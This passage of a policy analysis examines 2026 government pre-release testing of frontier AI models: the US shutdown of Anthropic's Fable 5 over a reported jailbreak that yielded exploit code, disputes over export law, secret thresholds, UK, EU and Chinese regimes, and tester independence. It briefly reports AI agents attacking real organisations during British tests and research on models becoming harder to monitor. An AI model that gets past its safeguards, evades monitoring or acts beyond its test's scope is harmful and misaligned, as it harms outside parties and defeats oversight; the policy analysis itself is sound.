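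The record would also need to include what the tests covered, how long they took, whether the developer changed anything, and incidents inside laboratories as well as after release. Without the internal incidents, the Hugging Face breach wouldn't count as a miss. The record would have to cover many models before it showed much about rare disasters. If evaluators cleared 30 models and none caused serious harm, the true rate of misses could still be as high as about 10%, by the same rule of thumb. The record would show sooner whether evaluators raise too many false alarms and whether developers fix the problems reported to them.

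AISI could start publishing its evaluators' predictions now. It had tested more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, and many of those models are old enough that the predictions would give little help to an attacker.

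## Whether a government can be trusted with early access

Officials can use early access to models for purposes other than safety, so more accurate tests would not settle whether governments should have it. They could favour one company over another, or keep a powerful hacking tool for their own spies. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced two Anthropic models off the market and got OpenAI to limit a launch to about 20 customers. Both happened within four weeks of Executive Order 14409, which had called the government's review of new models voluntary.

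### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter requiring a licence for foreign users arrived three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time. It threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm of a customer that sued, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

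Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story on iTnews, reported that the same letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models. Both accounts can be right, because the letter apparently named the users officials were worried about but did not describe the technical finding that had alarmed them.

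That finding was the jailbreak that Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, had reported. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

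Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, and that all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument.

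The episode is awkward for supporters of early access because the government had already been given early access to the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The Commerce Department then acted within about a day on a report from another company.

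### A doubtful legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export bureau tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The bureau had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

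Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems with Lutnick's letter. The first is that the regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners, including a nurse in Canada. The second is that using a model may not count as an export. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners apply only to a "release" of it, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, and the bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

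The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Review* responds that people can also reverse-engineer a program from the version that computers run, but the rules on releases to foreigners do not cover that version.

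Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal authority plausible. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify controlling those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would need evidence that Anthropic's filters couldn't block them. He also noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests many legislators doubted the existing law covered it.

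The legal case is clearest for Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom can access the model weights. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring them might remove the researchers needed to fix the problem.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, the customer that had sued, dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. A commerce secretary could therefore send another such letter under the same disputed authority without consulting the agencies that had tested the model.

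### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it was the version with fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give it to "certain trusted partners", writing that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026). Officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

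Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department had shut down a product whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

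The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign engineers to work beside government evaluators, and reserve computing power for official testing. Anthropic had been doing some of this already, and the additions should make the tests better. But Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse while its best product was off the market.

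### OpenAI's 20 customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the day Mythos 5 returned. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) said the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, and that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. But *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that only customers approved by the administration, roughly 20 of them, could use the model. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, added that the government was approving them one by one.

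The public release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the process as a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. According to Quartz (2026), Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part. CAISI did the evaluation, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions.

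This went much better than the Fable 5 affair. The government acted before the launch, its testing centre did the technical work, and nobody lost a product they were already using. But there was no public standard for imposing or lifting the restriction. OpenAI said the model did not cross its own critical threshold for cyber risk and objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were deciding who got the newest models with "No law. No process. No oversight."

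### Whether the scheme is still voluntary

In July CNBC reported that a new administration programme called Gold Eagle would require companies to get official approval for each partner in a model launch, including the partners in Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the choice had moved from the laboratories to the government. Quartz (2026) called Gold Eagle a clearinghouse programme. If it is the clearinghouse that Order 14409 set up to handle software flaws, its job has grown considerably.

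A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said, "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." This is probably legally correct for GPT-5.6 Sol, since no order compelled OpenAI to limit the launch. But the official's claim is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Fable 5, which did need a licence. When that model returned, Lutnick posted that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Gold Eagle report relied on anonymous sources and is weaker evidence than either of the June cases.

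A rough calculation shows why a company might agree to a request it could legally refuse. Suppose each day of delay before a launch costs it 1 unit, and each day without a product its customers already rely on costs 3. A 13-day limited preview then costs at most 13 units, and an 18-day shutdown costs 54. Refusing is the worse choice if the company thinks the chance that it leads to a shutdown is above 13/54, or about 24%. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so a cautious company might plan for a 60-day shutdown. That would cost 180 units, and a chance of about 7% would be enough to make the company agree.

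For a large American developer in the summer of 2026, the scheme was voluntary in law but only partly in practice. Early access did not necessarily cause the problem, because Lutnick used export law and acted on Amazon's report, and he could have done both even if no government evaluator had seen Fable 5. Early access lets officials apply pressure earlier, when a delay harms the company less. It also gives them better information, which would have helped Anthropic in June if anyone had consulted CAISI first.

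### One agency sets the threshold and applies it

The NSA both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models pass it. In its paper on Order 14409, the Federation of American Scientists argues that combining the two jobs concentrates authority and makes the results less credible. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 and a new model scores 58. The agency could exempt the model, or lower the threshold to 55 so that the model is covered. Because the threshold and the score are both secret, a rival company couldn't tell whether the agency had treated all companies alike.

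Defenders of the arrangement can reply that few organisations know enough about foreign hacking to do either job, and that the director has to consult other officials first. The designation also does little by itself, since the company may decline to share the model. An error would therefore do fairly little harm as long as the framework remains voluntary. If officials began using the designation to justify requiring a licence, as they could under the theory in Lutnick's letter, a secret threshold with no appeal would be much harder to defend.

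### Partners chosen without public criteria

A bank that gets a powerful model a month early can repair its systems before its competitors can, so officials who choose the recipients are handing out something valuable. They have not disclosed how they choose. In June the administration hadn't revealed how it would vet organisations for Mythos 5 or what criteria it would use to choose them, DW reported. The list of GPT-5.6 Sol's first customers was also secret, and there was no way to apply to join it, according to the law firm Steptoe. In August the administration decided not to publish the list of trusted partners under the new framework, Fortune reported.

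Nobody has shown that officials rewarded friends or excluded critics, but an excluded company would have trouble proving bias because it has no published criteria to compare itself with. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules can't govern such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

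The companies' own choices were not obviously fairer. Quartz noted that large business customers were among the most common beneficiaries when Anthropic and OpenAI picked the recipients. A developer has a commercial reason to favour a customer that spends millions, while a government might put a rural water utility first. Publishing the recipients' names would show attackers whose accounts to steal to reach the model, which is a reason to keep the list secret but not the rules for getting onto it.

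### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI, now called CAISSI, has had trouble keeping a leader. Its director left the job within days of being hired in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to ABC News.

On 12 October Reuters cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources and they differ on how formal the change was, but both describe a shift towards the centre's staff reporting to the White House. The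 White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Critics worry that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Cairncross would be a natural focus for that worry, because he reportedly ordered a stop in June to the publication of evaluations, and he then took part in the talks over GPT-5.6 Sol. The government may also acquire a financial interest in the results. Trump has suggested it could own stakes in leading AI companies, and Altman confirmed in July that talks about this were continuing. A government that owned part of OpenAI would stand to gain if a review delayed a rival.

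The administration said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders therefore needed to be closer to decisions about AI. The Fable 5 affair supports this. Lutnick's department acted without consulting other agencies, and an evaluator in the right meeting might have told officials that much weaker models could do what Amazon had found. Others think a closer connection could bring the centre more of the attention and money it needs.

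The centre was not independent of politicians before, either, since Lutnick is in the cabinet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, also belongs to a cabinet department. But it publishes its results, so the public would notice if a cabinet secretary tried to hide a bad one. Ending the restrictions on publication would probably do more for CAISI's independence than moving three people back to the Commerce Department.

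### Testers who may also want the weapon

The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also find them in a foreign ministry's. If the agency's evaluators found a serious software flaw during a 30-day review of a model, they could report it so that it gets fixed or keep it for an intelligence operation. Rules the White House published in 2017 require agencies to weigh public security against intelligence value when making this choice. The rules allow agencies to keep some flaws secret, and they were written for human researchers, who found far fewer flaws.

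The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence that a government may want a model without its developer's limits. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. But by late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and adopt new Anthropic models, Axios reported.

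Courts have disagreed about the designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) explains that a federal court in California found a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation two to one. The majority accepted the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That reasoning matters for testing because a developer can watch and limit what people do with a model on its own servers, but not with a copy in a government building.

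The dispute was about the terms of a purchase, though, and no public evidence shows that evaluators have passed a test copy to anyone planning an attack. A government can also buy most models after their release, so a few weeks' head start may add little. But developers give CAISI versions with the safeguards removed for testing, which they don't normally sell and which an intelligence agency would have good reason to want.

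The dispute also makes it harder to tell why the government issued the June order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. But the original complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors, and two weeks later the administration also restrained OpenAI, though by request rather than by order. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The known facts fit either explanation. If the government had published a standard, outsiders could at least have checked whether it was applied to both companies.

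### Keeping test copies secure

A thief who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring, and a test version may lack safeguards. Weights held by a government could still be stolen. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. A month later attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted hospitals across Britain. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

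Evaluators can test a model most safely by sending their questions to the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave the company. But the developer could then see the questions, which in classified testing may be as sensitive as the model. Under the August framework, officials would reportedly store the models on secure government systems instead. This protects the questions but leaves one government holding several companies' most valuable products.

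A second copy of a model gives thieves a second target, however well the first is protected. Companies suffer thefts and leaks too, so a developer's copy is not necessarily safer than the government's. Evaluators can also lose control of a model without a theft, as AISI did during its cyber tests in July. The simplest way to limit the danger would be to require the government to delete its copy after the 30 days, but outsiders cannot check whether the framework does so because it is unpublished.

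### What the proposed remedies would fix

One of the Federation of American Scientists' two main proposals is for federally funded research centres to assess the testing standards. The Defense Department would appoint the centres, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The federal programme for approving cloud services already works this way, with outside assessors checking a product before officials authorise it. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, which keeps the centres independent of AI companies.

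This would address the concern that the NSA's double role could lead to honest mistakes, but it would do less about political pressure. The centres depend on federal support and must have a long-term relationship with their sponsoring agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre sponsored by the Defense Department would be checking another part of the same department. A sponsor in a different department would help somewhat, as would a rule that assessors report their disagreements to Congress.

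The second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function. For example, a company that runs a regional electricity grid or a group that maintains widely used software might qualify. Applicants could then see whether they had a case for being included, and officials would find it harder to exclude one for political reasons. The proposal would be stronger if officials also had to give reasons for a refusal. The selection would still not be fully independent, because NIST answers to the commerce secretary, who sent the June letter.

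In a separate plan, the federation proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) mainly responds to companies' habit of producing their own evaluations or choosing their own assessors. The body could also help limit government misuse by creating a group of qualified people who work for neither the companies nor the government and could dispute an official finding.

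Anthropic has proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion if Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit, and officials would have had to explain why it justified a worldwide shutdown. But the scale comes from companies that sell models, and a commerce secretary would not have to use it. CAISI or an outside body would be a more credible owner of the scale.

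None of these measures would prevent a repeat of 12 June, because Lutnick didn't use the testing system; only a law could. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rasser answers the objection that industry would capture his proposed review agency by pointing to June, when officials acted on one company's unverified claims about another's product. A law could require written reasons, an independent technical check within days and a quick court hearing, with classified evidence heard in private. It could also forbid agencies to use test copies for anything except testing, and set a date for deleting them.

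Congress would have to limit the "is informed" letter at the same time. Otherwise, an official who expected the new agency to refuse could bypass it by sending another letter.

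## Whether national regimes can be consistent across countries

An American law that limited the commerce secretary's powers would bind only American officials. Developers sell the same model in dozens of countries, and each country can test, restrict or ignore it under its own rules. Developers want to avoid repeating the same work for every government, and governments want to know whether they can rely on each other's findings. Both depend on how consistent the national regimes are. In September 2026 even Britain and the United States, which had agreed in 2024 to test models together, fell out over who should see a new model first.

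### Four kinds of consistency

Regimes can be consistent in four ways:

- They cover the same models, so a model that one country examines doesn't escape examination in another.
- They use the same tests, or tests similar enough that a score means the same in London as in Washington.
- They get access at the same time relative to a model's release.
- They attach the same consequences to the same result, such as a warning, a delay or a ban.

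Two countries can match in some of these ways and differ in others. American and British testers both attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, so the coverage was the same and the timing was similar. The consequences differed, because the US government restricted the model three days after the launch and British users lost access without their government having any say.

| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
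|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models that pass a classified threshold; models from companies with CAISI agreements | Models that developers agree to share; published open-weight models | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the largest | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Tests | A classified cyber benchmark; CAISI's cyber, biological and chemical tests | AISI's own tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and loss of control | The developer's evaluations; the Commission can run its own | A security assessment, mostly of what the model writes |
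| Timing of access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Usually before release, with no fixed period | No routine testing by officials before release | Before the public launch |
| Consequences | None under the voluntary schemes; export controls in June 2026 | Advice to the developer and sometimes publication | Orders to restrict or withdraw a model, and fines | No lawful public launch without a filing |

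The differences would matter most if, for example, a Chinese company trained an open-weight model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and it turned out to be very good at hacking. The American framework would exclude the model because it is open, as it would exclude the open models that Meta and Nvidia are developing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The EU's extra duties would apply if the company put the model on the European market. AISI could test it once the weights were public, and Chinese officials would review the company's chatbot but not necessarily its hacking ability. Possibly none of the four governments would measure the danger before the model was published.

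### Britain's voluntary access

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no British law obliges a developer to give it access to a model. The company and AISI agree on what the testers will get and for how long. AISI then runs its tests and tells the company what it found, and the company decides what to do. AISI may publish some results later. A company can refuse at any stage without giving a reason.

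The access can still be very deep. For the July tests that went wrong, Anthropic disabled the cyber safeguards it puts on its generally released models. Developers agree to such access partly because they get expert testing from a well-funded government body. A good report from a respected institute also helps them with customers and ministers.

A government can lose access to a foreign company's models if the company's own government asks it to stop providing them. Britain could pass a law demanding access, but a British court can't easily compel a company in San Francisco, so Britain would have to threaten to exclude the company from its market. The changes that ministers planned in October would have tightened the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses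 ban*. They would not have created a right of access.

### China's filing rules

China is the only one of the four where a company needs to clear an official process before offering a chatbot to the public. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. They took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. A provider has to carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any general chatbot.

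The process has four steps:

1. The company, or an assessor it hires, checks the training data and the model's answers.
2. The company sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with documents such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the file and may question the model themselves. They then pass the application to the national office.
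4. If the regulator accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list.

The company also files a description of its algorithm in a separate registry, under rules from 2022.

TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, sets out what the assessment should measure. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 at random, and the model must answer at least 90% of these acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. This last limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. A national standard that builds on TC260-003 took effect in November 2025.

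In China, a filing works much like a licence, since a company can't lawfully offer the service to the public without one. The consequences in China are therefore stricter than in Britain or America. The tests, however, are mostly about content. The 31 risks include political material that the government forbids, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. The tests were not designed to check whether an agent can break into a power company's network. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and not a condition of launch.

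The duty also applies to the service, not the model's weights. Z.ai needs a filing to run a chatbot in Beijing, but it is much less clear that the filing rules apply when the company publishes weights for a programmer in Brazil to download. Chinese agencies may test models for hacking ability in private, as American agencies do, but the public rules don't require it.

### The American request to keep models from Britain

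Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. Kelly (2026), citing a *Financial Times* report in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that the company had given American organisations access and that some people feared a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access, including to partners abroad. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI was still collaborating closely with Anthropic and other companies.

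According to Jones, OpenAI did the opposite that week and let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September and rated "critical" for cyber capability. So two American companies with models of similar sensitivity treated the same foreign tester differently within a few days.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not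 get access to these models. Since they were already on the market, AISI had presumably lost only early access and access to any versions with weaker safeguards, and could still use the public versions.

It isn't clear when the White House made the request. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ, dates it to late September and says that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1 afterwards. But AISI had already missed the model by 1 September, so that order can't be right. Either the White House asked Anthropic several weeks before Politico found out, or Anthropic held the model back for some other reason and the request came later. The first is more likely, because Anthropic was already coordinating access with the government.

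### The stated reasons and the reversal

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and the developers were American. The official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Kommersant reported that Trump had also said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

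The security reason makes sense for a wide release, because every new user is another possible attacker. It is weaker for AISI, whose staff are testing a model for an allied government. The institute's accident in July, when agents attacked real organisations during a test, would have been a better reason for caution. The official quoted by Politico didn't mention it.

The argument about nationality is stronger, because the Bletchley statement on testing made American models mainly an American responsibility. But under the statement, governments were also expected to share results abroad, and nothing in it called for other countries to wait. The claim of a consistent policy is also hard to reconcile with the testing of Fable 5 in June, when AISI and American officials both had access before its launch. AISI's early access to Astra fits the policy only if American testers had already finished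 with the model. Trump's objection to a global body doesn't apply to AISI, which belongs to one national government.

Britain's public response was mild. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the Americans privately. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher, citing the *Telegraph*, wrote that the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

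Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Nobody published the terms of the new arrangement, if there were any. The access therefore returned on the same basis as before, and another official could ask the companies to withdraw it. The reported reversal came forty days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, which is longer than the whole American review period.

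Britain does not seem to have kept quiet in exchange for the reversal. Narayan was due to say in a speech the next day that AI companies can't be left to regulate themselves, less than two weeks after Trump signed an accord asking them to do so.

### British and European access since then

Since October, AISI has tested at least one important American model before its release. On 2 December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its pre-deployment testing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the models tested included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so AISI had it within about four weeks of the reported reversal. AISI also tested a newer model, code-named DERWENT, and did not disclose its developer.

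The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes pre-deployment tests that had been running since May. The paper is good evidence that Britain's access to Anthropic's models has recovered. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Google, because AISI could have tested Astra before the dispute became public, and DERWENT could belong to anyone.

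The EU has had to wait longer. On 10 September, an EU spokesman announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA had already received GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) pointed out that selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months before ENISA did. Anthropic had already replaced it with Mythos 5.1, released nine days before the announcement. By early December, there was no public sign that the EU had received Mythos 5.1 or 5.2.

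ENISA got its copy by negotiation, although the Commission has a legal power to demand access under the AI Act. The Commission began instead by asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information on how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, the subject of AISI's December paper. Even these inquiries may end up in court, because lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

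Britain gets models before release despite having no legal right to test them, while the EU, which has that right, got Mythos 5 three months late. Skill and good relations seem to have mattered more than law so far. The EU could easily end up in the stronger position if a company or the White House shut both out, because only the EU could then impose a fine.

### A threshold that other countries can't see

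To cover the same models as the United States, another country has to know the US threshold. The published order doesn't include it, because both the cyber benchmark and the threshold are classified. The country also can't infer the threshold from past cases unless the US government discloses which models have passed it.

Suppose AISI gives four models scores of 52, 58, 63 and 70 on its own hacking test, and the NSA tells their developers that only the last two are covered. If AISI knew this, it could guess that the NSA's threshold lies between 58 and 63 on AISI's scale. That would work only if both tests ranked the models in the same order. If the NSA then moved the threshold, AISI would not notice until the NSA's decision about a model differed from what AISI expected.

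The US government could share the benchmark with a close ally, most likely Britain, whose signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has shared secrets with its American counterparts since the 1940s. But an ally that used the benchmark in a public rule would have trouble explaining its decisions to a company, a court or Parliament. Sharing the benchmark with all 27 EU countries would be even harder.

Public thresholds spread between countries more easily than secret tests. In 2024, Belfield listed an American executive order, the EU's AI Act, a draft Chinese law and the work of AISI as all using training computation to decide which models deserved extra scrutiny. The EU's presumption starts at 10²⁵ operations and the American order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10²⁶, but any government could read both and choose. Computation is a crude measure of danger, and a secret hacking test probably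 picks out dangerous models better, but nobody else can copy it.

The NSA could lessen this drawback without releasing its questions by publishing a description of the threshold, such as "completes an attack on a simulated company network without human help". Other countries could then build their own tests of the same ability. Attackers and rival governments would learn a little about what worries the United States, but AISI already publishes results of this kind.

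### Reviews in sequence and in parallel

Under the September request, Britain would have waited for the United States to finish its review before starting its own. If three governments each want 30 days with a model, their reviews take 90 days in sequence but only 30 if they all start together.

Three 30-day reviews in sequence take 90 days, which is a long time for a developer that releases models often. At an assumed pace of four models in seven weeks, a company would release one about every 12 days. If every model needed all three reviews, the company would have about seven under review at any time with sequential reviews, and two or three with parallel reviews. By the time the third government received a model, on day 61, the company would have finished about five newer ones.

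Testing in sequence doesn't reduce the testers' work. Each government still has each model for 30 days, so it has two or three of the company's models to test at once whether the three governments test in sequence or in parallel. One advantage of testing in sequence is that the second government can check whether the developer fixed the problems the first one found. In parallel, all three may spend a month testing a version that the developer is about to change.

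A staggered start would keep most of the benefits of both sequential and simultaneous testing. If Britain began a week after the United States, and the EU a week after Britain, the last review would end on day 44. American officials would get the first look they asked for in September, and the later testers would know about any serious flaw the Americans found in their first week. Companies would have to support three groups of testers at once, but that would be a much smaller burden than an extra six weeks of delay.

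A cheaper or smaller version of a model that governments have already tested could have only a short check, provided somebody confirms that it is less capable.

### What additional testers catch

More testers are useful only if they find different things. Suppose that a model has a serious flaw and each tester has a 60% chance of catching it. One tester misses it 40% of the time. If three testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

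0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

If the three testers run identical tests in identical conditions, the second and third will find what the first found, and the chance of missing the flaw stays at 40%. The extra reviews would take time and money and add only confidence that the first tester made no calculation errors.

Real testers fall somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated. They read the same research and often hire people from the same few companies. Suppose that the three testers succeed or fail together on half of all flaws and are independent on the other half. The chance that all three miss a flaw is then half of 40% plus half of 6.4%, or about 23%. That is much better than the 40% for fully correlated testers, but nearly four times the 6.4% for independent ones.

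If all countries use the same tests, their results are easy to compare, but extra testers are nearly worthless. The calculation also assumes that any tester's findings reach the developer. An additional test protects nobody if its findings stay in a classified file that the developer can't read.

Extra testers also raise more false alarms. If each tester wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, at least one of three independent testers will wrongly object to about 14% of them. Developers could accept that rate if an objection only required a written reply, but they would strongly resist it if any of the three governments could stop a release worldwide.

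### The network of testing institutes

The network of national institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, is the main body for making tests more consistent across countries. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. The network has no power over its members or companies, and it works mainly by having members run the same tests and compare results.

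In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, for academic knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. A larger group then tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain the work on cyberattacks.

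The language exercise shows that a network of institutes can catch problems a single institute would probably miss. A British evaluator, for example, is unlikely to notice that a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Telugu. The institutes also learned from the exercises how much results depend on small choices, such as how many attempts an agent gets or whether a person or another model marks the answers. Unless they agree on those choices, two countries could report different scores for the same model and suspect each other of bad faith.

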